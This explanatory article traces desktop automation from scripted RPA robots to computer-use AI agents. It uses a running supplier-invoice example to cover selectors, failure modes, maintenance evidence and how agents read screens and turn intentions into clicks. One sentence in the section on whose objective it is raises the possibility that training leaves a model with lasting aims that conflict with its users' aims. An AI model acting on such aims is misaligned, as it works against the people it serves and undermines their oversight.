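# From Rule-Based Desktop Automation to AI Agents That Pursue Goals on a User's Computer

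## What changes when software is given a goal instead of steps

Desktop automation is software that operates other software in place of a person. It opens programs, copies figures from one window to another, fills in forms and presses buttons. For decades, a person had to write down every step in advance. Since 2024, AI companies have released systems that take a goal in plain language and choose the steps themselves. These systems use the same screens, clicks and keystrokes, but while running they make the decisions that a person would otherwise have made when building the automation.

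### The basic terms

Rule-based automation follows steps and conditions that a person set in advance, such as "if the total is above 5,000, save the invoice as a draft". The software checks each invoice's total, but a person chose the test, the threshold and both outcomes.

Robotic process automation (RPA) is rule-based automation that works through other programs' user interfaces. Its "robots" are programs that imitate mouse and keyboard input. *What is Business Process Automation Anyway?* (Vu, Leopold and van der Aa, 2025) reviewed the websites of 18 leading vendors and found that all 18 sell both attended and unattended robots. An employee starts an attended robot when needed, for example to copy an invoice into the right system. Unattended robots run on a schedule or when an earlier step in the process triggers them. Because robots use the screen, they can operate a program without anyone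 altering it, even an old accounting package with no API (an interface through which one program sends requests directly to another).

People can build a robot without programming. About 55 percent of the vendors offer a recorder that turns a person's own clicks and typing into a robot, and around half offer a low-code platform, where the builder drags ready-made blocks into place. The term "low-code" describes how a person builds software, not how much the finished product decides for itself, and people now assemble AI agents from the same sort of blocks. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports on a global bank's trial of ten agent platforms. Several were low-code, including one from UiPath, a company that became known for RPA.

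A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given an instruction, it can write an answer, code, or a short structured command such as "click Save". Many current models also accept images as input, including screenshots. The model only produces output, so other software has to carry out the command.

An agent, in the older textbook sense, is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts toward a goal. In current products, the word usually means a language model working in a loop. The model picks an action, software performs it, and the model receives the result and picks again. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own process, but acknowledges that some of its customers use it for far more prescriptive designs. Sager, Meyer and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive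 Survey of Agents for Computer Use* that even scripted RPA robots are sometimes called agents.

A computer-use agent is an AI model, with its supporting software, that receives a goal and chooses its own actions on a computer. The supporting software, called the harness, supplies the model with observations, carries out its actions and enforces limits. Sager and colleagues count a system as a computer-use agent only if it carries out actions on the computer. A model that writes a script which then operates the interface therefore qualifies, while a chatbot that only explains how to enter an invoice does not.

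### One job, written as steps and as a goal

A small company receives supplier invoices by email and enters them into its accounting program. Someone building an RPA robot for this might write:

1. At 9:00 each weekday, open the mail folder "Invoices".
2. For each unread message with a PDF, save the PDF.
3. Read the supplier name, invoice number, date and total from their set places on the page.
4. In the accounting program, press "New bill" and type the four values into their fields.
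5. If the supplier is not on the supplier list, discard the bill, move the message to "Needs review" and go to the next one.
6. If the total is above 5,000, press "Save as draft". Otherwise press "Save".
7. Mark the message as read.

For a computer-use agent, the same person could write a paragraph:

> Enter the new supplier invoices from my "Invoices" mail folder into the accounting program. Use only those two applications. Do not enter any invoice twice, add new suppliers or pay anything. Leave invoices above 5,000 as drafts, and give me a list of any you could not enter.

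GitHub (2026), the Microsoft-owned service for storing and sharing code, advises users of its computer-use product to describe the outcome, the applications involved and any important constraints. The paragraph follows this advice.

Some instructions in one version have no direct counterpart in the other. The list of steps does not need to mention payment because no step pays anyone. An agent that can find the "Save" button can also find the "Pay" button, so the user has to rule payment out. The robot's only protection against duplicates is to mark messages as read, so an invoice that a supplier sends in two emails may well be entered twice. With a goal, the user asks for no duplicate entries and leaves the agent to work out how to check for them.

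| Decision | List of steps | Goal with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Which messages contain an invoice | Author: unread, in this folder, with a PDF | Agent, from the content of each message |
| Where the total is on the page | Author: a set place | Agent, for each layout |
| Whether "Acme Ltd" and "ACME Limited" are one supplier | Author: only an exact match counts | Agent |
| Which buttons to press, in what order | Author | Agent, one action at a time |
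| What to do with a credit note or a foreign currency | Nobody, unless the author foresaw it | Agent, within the constraints |
| When the job is finished | Author: no unread messages remain | Agent |
| The 5,000 limit | Author | User |
| Whether to enter invoices at all | The company | The company |

Most of the work that moves to the machine is interpretation, such as recognising an invoice, matching a name or handling a case that nobody wrote down. This is also the work that required a human clerk. The drawback is that checking has to happen later. Whoever wrote the seven steps can read them before the first run and see every route the robot could take. The agent's route doesn't exist until the agent takes it, so the user must either watch the run or inspect the bills afterwards.

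### Five designs on one scale

Ali and colleagues treat automation as a continuum. A system's place on it depends on how much of the "what" and the "how" of a task it settles at run time, and how much its builders settled at design time. An obvious objection is that every program decides something at run time; the robot decides whether a total exceeds 5,000. Their notation helps to locate the difference. They write an agent's behaviour as

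a_t = π(o_t, m_t; θ),  m_{t+1} = μ(m_t, o_t, a_t)

Here a_t is the action at step t, o_t is what the agent observes (such as the current screen), m_t is its memory of the task so far, and μ is the procedure that updates the memory after each action. The function π turns observation and memory into an action. A script fits the same formula, with π as a set of branches that a person wrote and can read. In an agent, π is a language model whose parameters θ were learned in training, so no one has written out what it will do when it encounters, for example, a credit note in Portuguese.

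A macro, at the fixed end of the range, replays a stored series of keystrokes or commands, typically inside one program. In the invoice example, it might fill in today's date and the usual tax code on a bill the clerk has already opened, while the clerk decides everything else.

An RPA robot handles the whole job across both programs, with conditions and a schedule. Vendors have added text recognition to this design so a robot can extract data from a scanned invoice, and about 70 percent of the vendors that Vu and colleagues examined sell such document processing. The person who builds the robot still decides the sequence of steps. Ali and colleagues describe these robots as deterministic but brittle when a user interface changes.

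A fixed workflow with a language model in one step keeps that sequence but leaves a single judgement to the model. Ordinary code fetches the invoice PDF, the model extracts the supplier, number, date and total whatever the layout, and code runs the remaining steps. The builder can add a check between steps, for example that the line items add up to the total, and stop the run if it fails. Anthropic calls a system a workflow when predefined code paths connect its models and tools, and recommends this design for well-defined tasks because it is predictable.

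An agent with a few approved tools also chooses the order in which to use them. Its builder might give it three tools, which read a message in the invoice folder, look up a supplier, and create a draft bill. The agent can look up a supplier twice under different spellings, or go back to an earlier email for a missing number, even if nobody planned those steps. It cannot pay a bill, because none of its tools does that.

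An agent that controls the whole desktop can use anything a person could click. This makes it useful for programs with no API or command line, the case GitHub highlights for its product. It also means that, unless another control blocks payments, "do not pay anything" is an instruction the model has to follow rather than a limit built into the system.

A model with access to the whole desktop has about the same role in choosing the next step as one limited to approved tools, but it has far more actions to choose from. The scale therefore combines the model's role in choosing with the range of actions available to it. A buyer who asks only how autonomous a product is can miss the range of actions, which determines how much damage a wrong choice could do. Products also switch between the two designs during a task. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) explains that Claude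 first looks for a connector, a ready-made link to a service such as a calendar, and uses the screen, mouse and keyboard only when none exists. Working through the screen is slower.

Giving software more freedom at run time does not in itself make it better. Anthropic advises developers to find the simplest design that works, since agents cost more and their errors can compound from step to step. Ali and colleagues recommend aiming for the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome, and report that most of the enterprise deployments they observed were workflows that used a model in some of the steps. Their report reflects one team's experience in and around a bank, where auditors have to be able to follow what happened, and a less regulated business might choose differently.

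### From screen scraping to desktop agents

Operating a program through its screen is an old idea. Packt's *How it all started* traces RPA to software testing in the 1990s and 2000s, when testers needed to click through an interface automatically and check the results. Their tools recorded a session and played it back. Testers, and later office workers, also used screen scraping, which pulls data out of one application's display for use in another.

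Three companies that sell robotic process automation were founded before the term existed. Future of Sourcing dates the founding of Blue Prism, a British firm, to 2001. Automation Anywhere says on the UK government's Digital Marketplace that it was founded in 2003. UiPath's co-founder Daniel Dines told TechTarget, for *The evolution of RPA, from macros to process transformation*, that the company began in a small apartment in Bucharest in 2005. The term "robotic process automation" arrived in 2012, and SS&C Blue Prism, as the firm is now called, says it coined it. Commercial success came later, and 451 Research (2019) judged that until 2016 the three vendors' "main achievement had been staying alive".

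Meanwhile, researchers were training software to operate computers from written instructions. Sager and colleagues cite such work from 2009, and most of the early systems learned by trial and error. Language models then displaced that approach because they could already interpret an instruction and reason about it.

Anthropic was the first major AI company to publicly offer a general model that could use a computer, releasing the feature as a beta for developers on 22 October 2024. In its launch announcement, *Introducing computer use* (2024), the company said it was teaching the model general computer skills, for use with software designed for people, instead of following the usual practice of making a specific tool for each task. In its example, a user asks the model to fill out a form with data from the user's computer and the web, and the model turns the request into a chain of commands,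 such as checking a spreadsheet, opening a browser and finding the right pages. Anthropic called the feature experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone".

OpenAI's Operator followed on 23 January 2025, as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which combined image understanding with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent worked in its own remote browser. It could therefore have entered the company's invoices only if both the mail and the accounting program ran as websites. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI integrated Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent.

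In 2026 the agents reached the user's own desktop. Anthropic released a research preview for Mac and Windows on 23 March. On 16 April OpenAI extended Codex, until then a programming assistant, to all the applications on a Mac. *Codex for (almost) everything* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several agents working in parallel, with their own cursors, while the user carries on in other windows. GitHub added computer use to its Copilot assistant on 1 October, in public preview on Mac and Windows, and demonstrated it on an expense report. Google added it to the Gemini app on 19 November, as Friedman (2026) announced in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* that Gemini finds the application a task needs, draws up a plan and works through it in a background window, and that the feature was at first only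 for paying subscribers in the United States.

Some agents run at least partly in the cloud rather than on the user's machine. OpenAI's Dots, launched on 29 September 2026, each have their own cloud computer. Deutscher notes that Meta's Muse agent can use both local applications and a virtual machine in the cloud, so it keeps working when the user's computer is offline.

### Whose objective it is

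The label "objective-based" means that someone specifies a task for this newer kind of automation by its result instead of its steps. It does not imply that the software has aims of its own. The objective is an input, much like an address entered into a car's navigation system. If the user replaces the paragraph about entering invoices with one about archiving them, the same agent, running the same model, archives them. The definitions in use reflect this. At the bank that Ali and colleagues studied, an agentic system is defined as pursuing a goal on behalf of a user or another system. Anthropic describes an agent as starting work from a person's command or a discussion with that person.

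An agent forms intermediate goals, such as finding Acme's record before creating a bill, based on the user's request and what is on the screen.

In some recent products, the user no longer states each task. Codex can schedule future work for itself, resume it days later and suggest what to do next. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page for Dots, promises finished work before the user has thought to ask. The user's objective is broad and long-lived, something like "keep my projects moving", and the system works out the particulars from documents, messages and past corrections. These products decide more of what to do at run time than an agent given a single batch of invoices, though they still work toward a purpose that a person supplied. The way someone words a task cannot show whether training could also leave a model with lasting aims that conflict with its users' aims.

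## How a rule-based desktop automation works and why it breaks

A new clerk could follow the seven steps for entering invoices, but no robot could run them as written. "Press Save" doesn't specify which window the button is in, how long to wait for it to appear, or what to do if it never appears. Most of the work of building an RPA robot is answering such questions in advance, and the robot breaks when one of those answers is no longer true.

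### From a list of steps to a running robot

A builder usually begins by recording the job or drawing it as a flowchart. As Vu and colleagues describe, a recorder can capture a clerk's actions across websites and local programs. But the recording covers only one run, in which the clerk typed "Acme Ltd" and pressed "Save". To turn that run into a procedure, the builder has to replace "Acme Ltd" with a variable, make the steps repeat for each message, and add conditions for cases that did not come up in the recording.

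For every button and field it uses, the robot needs a selector, which is a stored description of that control. A screen position could also identify a button, but UiPath's *About Selectors* warns that this can be unreliable. A selector instead lists attributes of the control and of whatever contains it, starting with the program's top window. In UiPath's format, a selector for the "Save" button might look like this:

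```
<wnd app='ledger.exe' title='New bill'/><ctrl role='push button' name='Save'/>
```

The robot looks for a window titled "New bill" that belongs to the program ledger.exe, then searches inside it for a push button named "Save". It clicks the button wherever it finds it, so the automation still works if the window moves. UiPath's development tool writes most selectors automatically, and the company advises builders to pick attributes whose values stay constant. A selector that included the window title "New bill 4417" would match only once. A selector with too little detail can match the wrong element. For example, a selector for "the third button in this window" still matches after an update inserts a new button, but the third button may now be "Delete".

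The builder also has to allow for delays. *How to conduct successful business process automation projects?* (Schlegel, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that a robot, like a person, must wait for a program to start or a page to load. The simplest solution is a fixed pause. A safer one is to make the robot wait until a particular control appears and give up after a time limit.

Builders divide the remaining errors into business exceptions, where the data break a rule (such as an unknown supplier), and application exceptions, where the software fails (such as a failed login). Retrying may fix a failed login, but it will not add a supplier to the list. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) recommends matching the response to the type of error. For example, if the second item in a queue causes a business exception, the robot should log it and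 prepare the applications for the third item.

Once the robot works, an administrator sets its schedule and gives it a login for each program. It is good practice to keep the passwords in an encrypted store, so that people who can read the script cannot read them too. Organisations do not always secure their robots well. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (GSA Office of Inspector General, 2024) found that the US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the federal government, broke its own IT security requirements for robots.

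Administrators rely on logs to learn whether a run worked. Monitoring tools show when an unattended robot ran and on which server, and let staff investigate errors or restart it. Only 8 of the 18 vendors that Vu and colleagues examined offered such monitoring.

### The invoice script and four changes

In readable pseudocode, the invoice robot looks like this. NEW_BILL and SAVE_DRAFT are selectors of the same kind as SAVE.

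```
 1  SAVE = <wnd app='ledger.exe' title='New bill'/><ctrl role='push button' name='Save'/>
 2  at 09:00 each weekday:
 3    for each unread message with a PDF in folder "Invoices":
 4      try:
 5        supplier, number, date, total = text at four set places on page 1
 6        click NEW_BILL, then wait up to 30 seconds for the bill form
 7        type supplier, number, date and total into their fields
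 8        if supplier is not on the supplier list: raise "unknown supplier"
 9        if total > 5000: click SAVE_DRAFT
10        else: click SAVE
11        wait up to 30 seconds for the text "Bill saved"
12        mark message as read; log number, total and time
13      on any error:
14        log the error with a screenshot; close the form without saving
15        move message to "Needs review"
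```

Suppose an update renames the "Save" button "Save bill". At line 10 the robot finds no control that matches SAVE, so after a time limit it raises an error, closes the form and moves the message to "Needs review". Every invoice of 5,000 or less fails this way, while larger ones still go through as drafts. No wrong figures enter the books, and the repair is quick because the builder can point to the button again in UiPath's selector editor. The builder could have avoided the failure by allowing approximate matches, which UiPath supports for button names, but a selector loose enough to accept "Save bill" might also accept "Save and pay".

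A new invoice layout can do more harm. Acme redesigns its invoices and puts the amount before tax where the total used to be. The next invoice is for 4,500 plus 900 in tax, or 5,400 in total. Line 5 reads 4,500. This is a valid number below the limit, and Acme is on the supplier list, so the robot saves the bill instead of leaving it as a draft, and logs a success. The bill is 900 too low, and Acme's later invoices will go wrong in the same way until someone compares a bill with its PDF or Acme asks for the missing money.

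ISACA, an association of IT auditors, warns in *Key Considerations for Robotic Process Automation* of a related fault. A robot that reads text off the screen can misread a decimal point, with grave financial consequences. The builder can guard against both faults by having the robot also read the tax and the pre-tax amount and check that they add up to the total, but has to think of the problem first.

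At the end of the month, the accounting program slows down and takes 40 seconds to save a bill. The robot waits 30 seconds at line 11, doesn't detect "Bill saved", and moves the message to "Needs review". The program finishes saving ten seconds later, so a clerk who finds the message and enters the invoice by hand creates a duplicate. With a fixed pause at line 6, the robot would also start typing after the pause even if the form hadn't opened.

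An unexpected dialog can stop the whole run. Suppose a new version of the accounting program shows the message "This invoice number already exists. Save anyway?" The dialog blocks the form, so "Bill saved" never appears and line 11 times out. Line 14 then tries to close the form but fails because the dialog is still open. The script has no instructions for an error inside the error branch, so it stops and leaves the remaining invoices unread. A builder in a hurry might add a line that presses "Yes" whenever a dialog appears. The script would then keep running, but it would also enter the duplicate invoices that the warning is meant to prevent.

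Companies do encounter robots that carry on with wrong data. Marc Eulerich and three other accounting researchers interviewed 26 people involved with RPA at a Fortune 500 company. According to Accounting Today's *5 key challenges with RPA*, they found that when a process changes, robots may proceed as usual and supply bad data, and the person using it may not notice. *UFO2* (2025), which presents an AI-based alternative to RPA, also warns that reordered buttons or relabelled menus can break a script silently.

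### What fixed steps provide

Because its steps are fixed, the script performs the same actions whenever it is given the same invoice and the same screens, so a builder can reproduce a fault and confirm that a repair worked. The script is also fast, since it does not call a model between clicks. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) found a script faster and steadier than an agent on a laboratory's web portal with a stable interface.

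An auditor can trace each action to a line that a person wrote. If a bill for 4,900 went straight into the books, the auditor can find the reason in line 9. Schlegel and colleagues list this verifiability among RPA's attractions for banks and insurers.

The company can read the script before the first run and also test it on last month's invoices, comparing the script's bills with the clerk's. Neither check would reveal Acme's new layout, because that change comes later and from outside the company.

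RPA can bring large gains when the work is narrow and regular. *A Data-Driven Framework for Identifying and Prioritizing RPA Opportunities in Healthcare Processes* (2026) cites a hospital that cut 380 minutes from each cycle of an administrative process. The hospital combined RPA with a redesign of the process, so the time saved cannot be attributed to RPA alone.

### What upkeep costs in practice

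For *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) interviewed business leaders who had run RPA projects and chose two organisations for case studies. One is a hospital that automated part of its billing. The other is a large company that sells to other businesses and automated one invoice-processing workflow.

| | Hospital | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up time | About 18 months | Over 12 months |
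| Set-up cost | Tens of thousands of dollars | $150,000 for the vendor, $100,000 for consultants, and three full-time staff |
| Accuracy | No separate figure | 60 percent at first, 95 percent after six months |
| Upkeep | Vendor oversees the robot; managers review its output | Two full-time staff monitor the robot; an outside firm reviews batches |
| Labour saved | About a fifth of one full-time job | Five people do the work of 20 |

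The hospital's robot handled two narrow workflows, for one insurer and one department. Quarterly updates to the electronic health record and constant changes to insurers' websites kept breaking it. The hospital eventually built a custom API to make the robot more reliable, though RPA is meant to avoid that kind of work.

A wrongly processed invoice could cost the business tens of thousands of dollars, so two employees watched the robot full time. Even at 95 percent accuracy, 50 of every 1,000 invoices would go wrong. Yet the robot let five people do a job that had taken 20, a large return on the amounts in the table. The company still declined to extend RPA to other workflows because it had found the first project too painful and only about half of the workflows it wanted to automate seemed feasible.

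These cases show in detail what can go wrong, but not how often. The figures are managers' estimates, and Wornow and colleagues chose the two organisations for a paper that proposes a replacement for RPA.

Other evidence on failure is patchy. Schlegel and colleagues mention that 30 to 50 percent of RPA projects fail, but the figure is too weak to use as an estimate because they took it from a 2019 work by other authors and do not say what counts as a failure.

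*Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023) reports measurements from twelve automated processes, most of them in banking. The robots completed between 5 and 100 percent of cases, depending on the process, with a median of 92 percent. Four processes fell below 70 percent. Průcha mostly chose processes that had recently gone live and needed repair, so the sample probably makes RPA look worse than it usually is. Bad input data, odd formats and payments in an unexpected currency, which Průcha lists as complications, would also cause problems for the invoice robot.

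Published accounts of RPA projects may overrepresent successes. *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), a review of 63 publications, found that the literature covered only successful projects. *Towards Quantifying the Effects of Robotic Process Automation* (Wewerka and Reichert, 2020) checked the promised benefits against data from twelve projects in the car industry. The data did not confirm that RPA shortened the time per case or improved quality.

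US government audits are strong evidence that agencies overstated or failed to document the savings from their robots, but the audits do not measure how often robots broke. The housing department reported 14 robots that saved 13,644 hours of work a year, but its inspector general found seven robots and 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023). The GSA claimed that over 70 robots saved more than 240,000 hours a year, but auditors concluded in 2023 that it lacked the evidence to support this. By June 2026 the agency had carried out the corrective actions it had promised, according to *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (GSA Office of Inspector General, 2026).

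Maintenance is harder to quantify. *How to Keep RPA Maintainable?* (2020), which draws on four case studies, warns that maintenance can become a heavy burden once an organisation has many robots. Eulerich and colleagues found that companies frequently underestimate the cost of RPA, including maintenance and security, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. These findings are good reason to budget for maintenance, but none of these works establishes a typical failure rate, because none follows a representative sample of robots over time.

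### Easier to write, no easier to foresee

Low-code tools removed much of the work of writing the steps. Recorders and automatic selectors produce a first draft, and Schlegel and colleagues note that visual programming lets technically minded staff in a business department build and, to some extent, maintain their own robots. Of the 18 vendors in Vu and colleagues' study, 14 had marketplaces or libraries of ready-made automations. A newcomer still needs three to six months of experience to become proficient, according to a leading vendor's estimate cited by Wornow and colleagues.

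The builder still has to know which cases will occur. An experienced clerk knows that a credit note can look like an invoice, that a second email from Acme may be only a reminder, and that one supplier sometimes bills in euros. The clerk may never have listed these cases, and a recording of one ordinary invoice will not show them. Wornow and colleagues trace RPA's main problems to this tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but find hard to put into rules. At the hospital, the project required long exchanges with the vendor to reduce each workflow to actions that were always correct.

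When robots are easy to build, companies can easily lose track of them. Vu and colleagues caution that business users cannot always anticipate the technical effects of what they build or how it relates to existing systems. At the company that Eulerich and colleagues studied, one leader knew of 185 robots and admitted there could be more. The external auditor found robots that mattered to the audit but that the financial reporting team did not know about. Leaders there also worried that employees would forget how to do the automated work themselves, and that the people who built the robots would leave without documenting them.

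Vendors have begun to fill some of the gaps with language models. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes established RPA and workflow platforms that now include blocks for calling an AI agent, for example to send an incoming message to the right employee.

### ECLAIR, an early attempt to replace the script

Wornow and colleagues went further and tried to automate workflows without a hand-written script. Their system, ECLAIR, used models that interpret both text and images, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4, to learn a workflow, carry it out and check the result. They tested it on 30 tasks on practice websites for managing software projects and online shops. They chose tasks that an earlier GPT-4 agent had failed, so that agent's score on this set was zero by design.

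In a test of learning, human annotators recorded themselves doing each task. GPT-4 wrote step-by-step guides from screenshots and a log of clicks and keystrokes, and a human judge found 93 percent of the guides good enough to complete the task. When GPT-4 had only a short description of the task, 60 percent were good enough.

Carrying out the tasks proved harder. ECLAIR completed 17 percent of them without a guide and 40 percent with a human-written one. The model could therefore replace the selectors and branches of a script, but it still benefited greatly from written steps. With the guide, it chose the right next action 92 percent of the time but often failed to match that action to the right control on the page. In one case, the guide's next step was to click the profile button, but the page's code identified the icon as an image, and the model did not select it.

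GPT-4 was better at judging whether a workflow was complete. When it classified one as complete, it was right 90 percent of the time, and it recognised 84 percent of completed workflows. It did poorly at judging whether an action was possible on the current screen, recognising only 36 percent of the cases where it was.

Wornow and colleagues judged 40 percent far below what a company would need. They proposed that even an imperfect system becomes worth using once it saves more than its errors cost to correct. The business in their case study had accepted a robot that was 95 percent accurate, with two people monitoring it.

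## How an agent reads the screen and acts on it

ECLAIR usually chose the right next step but often failed to find the control for it. Newer computer-use agents are much better at finding controls, though they still work in the same loop between model and harness.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose an agent has just filled in the last field of a bill for Acme. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the user's goal and a record of the earlier actions and their results. The model returns a short structured command to left-click at (612, 340), where it has located the "Save" button. The harness performs the click, takes another screenshot and adds both to the record. If the new screenshot shows "Bill saved", the model can go on to the next invoice.

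In pseudocode:

```
history = [goal, screenshot()]
repeat at most 200 times:
  reply = model(history)
  add reply to history
  if reply contains no action: return reply to the user
  for each action in reply, in order:
    result = perform(action)
    add result to history
    if result is an error: skip the remaining actions
  add screenshot() to history
stop with "step limit reached"
```

Unlike the robot's script, this code contains nothing about invoices, suppliers or totals, so the same loop could archive email or book a train. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, lists 17 actions that are equally general, such as taking a screenshot, zooming in on a region, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing a key and waiting. The actions refer only to points, keys and text, not to buttons or fields.

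The loop ends when the model sends a reply with no action in it, so it ends too early if the model wrongly treats the task as finished. The step limit stops a model that would otherwise keep trying and running up charges. Anthropic's sample code stops after 10 rounds by default, and the sample in OpenAI's developer guide stops after 20.

### What the agent can observe

A screenshot works with any program that appears on the screen, and it shows details that are hard to describe in text, such as the layout of a scanned invoice. Sager and colleagues found that research was moving from text toward images as the agent's main observation.

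Images are expensive, however. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for model use. Each call has to include the record so far, so the total cost grows faster than the number of steps. If the harness adds one screenshot per step and keeps them all, a run of 50 steps sends 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 images, or between 1.3 and 2.3 million tokens. Harnesses reduce the cost by dropping old screenshots or caching the unchanged part of the record.

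A screenshot also leaves out whatever the program hasn't drawn. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, describe the problem formally. Let s be the program's state, meaning its files, databases and settings. The agent never observes s itself, only

o_pix = f(s) or o_state = g(s)

where f draws the screen and g is a query, such as reading a cell from a spreadsheet file. Different states can produce the same picture, so f has no inverse, and no model can work out s from the picture alone, however good its vision is. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 5,400 may contain that number or a formula that adds up to it. A list of bills may look free of duplicates because the duplicate is below the edge of the window.

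This argument applies to a single screenshot. An agent can scroll down the list or click the cell to reveal the formula, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But each of these actions adds a step, and the model has to infer that something might be hidden.

The accessibility tree is the list of controls that an operating system provides for screen readers. For the bill form, an agent might receive something like this:

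```
window "New bill"
  1 text field "Supplier"  value "Acme Ltd"
  2 text field "Total"     value "5400.00"
  3 button "Save"
  4 button "Save as draft"
```

This text is short and exact, so the model can answer "click 3" and the harness can look up where the third control is. RPA selectors rely on the same kind of names and roles. The main weakness of both methods is that the program's developers have to supply this information. A program that draws its own buttons may expose only a single unnamed rectangle, and a remote desktop session may appear as one large image containing the whole accounting program. Large programs can cause the opposite problem, a tree with thousands of entries that takes more processing than a screenshot.

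For a web page, the agent can also read the document object model (DOM), the structure of text, links and fields from which the browser draws the page. The DOM includes off-screen text and often hidden or covered elements, so an agent may try to press a button that no person could see. It doesn't describe the contents of pictures or of charts drawn pixel by pixel. Pages that look similar can also have very different DOMs. Sager and colleagues criticise research agents that depend on unrealistically clean HTML, the code behind a page, and recommend images because images are more uniform across programs.

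Yang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, reading the program's state first and looking at the screen only when necessary. The recommendations differ partly because Sager and colleagues, who collected papers from 2018 to 2024, were concerned about agents that work on one website and fail on the next. Yang and colleagues used a 2026 model that can find the relevant file on a computer and work out its format, so it depends less on every program having the same structure. Because either source can lack the information an agent needs, some products combine them. GitHub's computer-use feature reads both an application's accessible content and its visual appearance, and on a Mac it needs the user's permission for each.

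Even a harness that takes screenshots can miss part of the screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a dropdown menu that the operating system draws outside the web page. If the harness captures only the page, the menu doesn't appear in the screenshot. The model then seems bad at using menus because it can't see this one.

### From "press Save" to a point on the screen

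Grounding means turning an intention such as "press Save" into the exact control or position to act on. A model with an accessibility tree can name an entry in it, but a model with only a screenshot has to give coordinates, which most general models could not do until late 2024. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted in October 2024 that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this and that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not.

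Before then, developers used workarounds. Some drew numbered labels over the controls and asked the model to choose a number, and others passed the model's description of a button to a second model trained only to locate things on the screen. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) reports that training has made both workarounds unnecessary. A single model now writes coordinates such as "612, 340" as ordinary text, with no special component for pointing.

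Much of the training material can come from software. A browser stores the position of each button it draws, so a program can open a page, take a screenshot and record the coordinates of the "Save" button's centre. Repeating this over many pages gives the model a huge number of screenshots labelled without human work. Aggarwal and Welleck describe a second phase in which developers build practice environments and reward the model for completing whole tasks.

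Training data also comes from recordings of people using their own computers. XLANG, a research group, built a recorder that runs in the background on a volunteer's computer and saves the screen video, the mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree. The group collected 22,500 tasks this way on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, and converted them into examples that pair a screen with the correct next action. Its largest model, released in 2025, scored 92.9 percent on one test of finding controls. It scored 60.8 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screens from professional software, where the model has to find small icons on a crowded screen instead of large, familiar buttons.

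The model can also find the right point and the harness still click in the wrong place. AI companies limit the size of the images their models accept, so harnesses often shrink the screenshot first. Suppose the user's screen measures 2560 × 1440 pixels and the harness shrinks the picture to 1280 × 720. The model finds "Save" at (612, 340) in the small picture. To click it, the harness has to convert each coordinate:

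x = 612 × 2560 / 1280 = 1224
y = 340 × 1440 / 720 = 680

The button is therefore at (1224, 680) on the real screen. If the developer forgets the conversion, the harness clicks at (612, 340), halfway between the button and the top left corner. That point is at (306, 170) in the small picture, where the "Supplier" field might be. The click would put the cursor in that field, and whatever the agent types next would change the supplier's name.

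With this screen, the error in each direction is as large as the coordinate. A click meant for a menu at (20, 15) in the small picture would land only 20 pixels to the left of the menu and 15 above it, which may be close enough to work. A developer who tests the harness on a menu in the corner may therefore miss the error. High-resolution Mac displays can produce the opposite error, because a screenshot may have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system used for clicking. An unconverted click then lands too far down and to the right.

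Anthropic recommends 1280 × 720 as a safe starting size for its Claude 4.6 models. These models accept images up to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total, so the largest picture of this screen that fits is about 1430 × 804. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts up to 3.75 million pixels, enough for the screen at full size.

Shrinking the screenshot also destroys detail. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840-pixel-wide screen is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 × 720 picture. The zoom action helps by giving the model one region at full resolution. Anthropic also suggests using keyboard shortcuts for very small targets and placing the written instruction before the image, so that the model already has the instruction when it processes the image. In Anthropic's tests, cutting the screenshot into tiles or drawing a coordinate grid over it did not reliably help.

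Even with correct scaling, the model can click the exact centre of the wrong control, because controls such as "Save", "Save as draft" and "Save and pay" look much alike.

### Clicks, calls and commands

Entering one invoice with the mouse and keyboard takes about ten actions: click "New bill", click and type in each of four fields, and click "Save". If the accounting program has an API, the agent could make a single call instead:

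```
create_bill(supplier="Acme Ltd", number="A-1093",
            date="2026-11-30", total=5400, status="draft")
```

With access to a terminal or a programming language, the agent could write a short script that reads every PDF in the folder and makes this call for each one. In effect, it would be writing its own single-use rule-based automation.

Commands also give clearer results than screens do. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which compares the two kinds of agent, notes that terminal programs return an exit code that indicates whether they succeeded, whereas an agent has to interpret a screenshot. It also warns that commands have larger consequences and are harder to reverse. One wrong line in the script could change every bill in the folder before anyone notices. *ClawGUI* (2026), which describes an agent that uses both methods, adds that users can watch a pointer move across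 the screen and step in, but cannot do so with a command.

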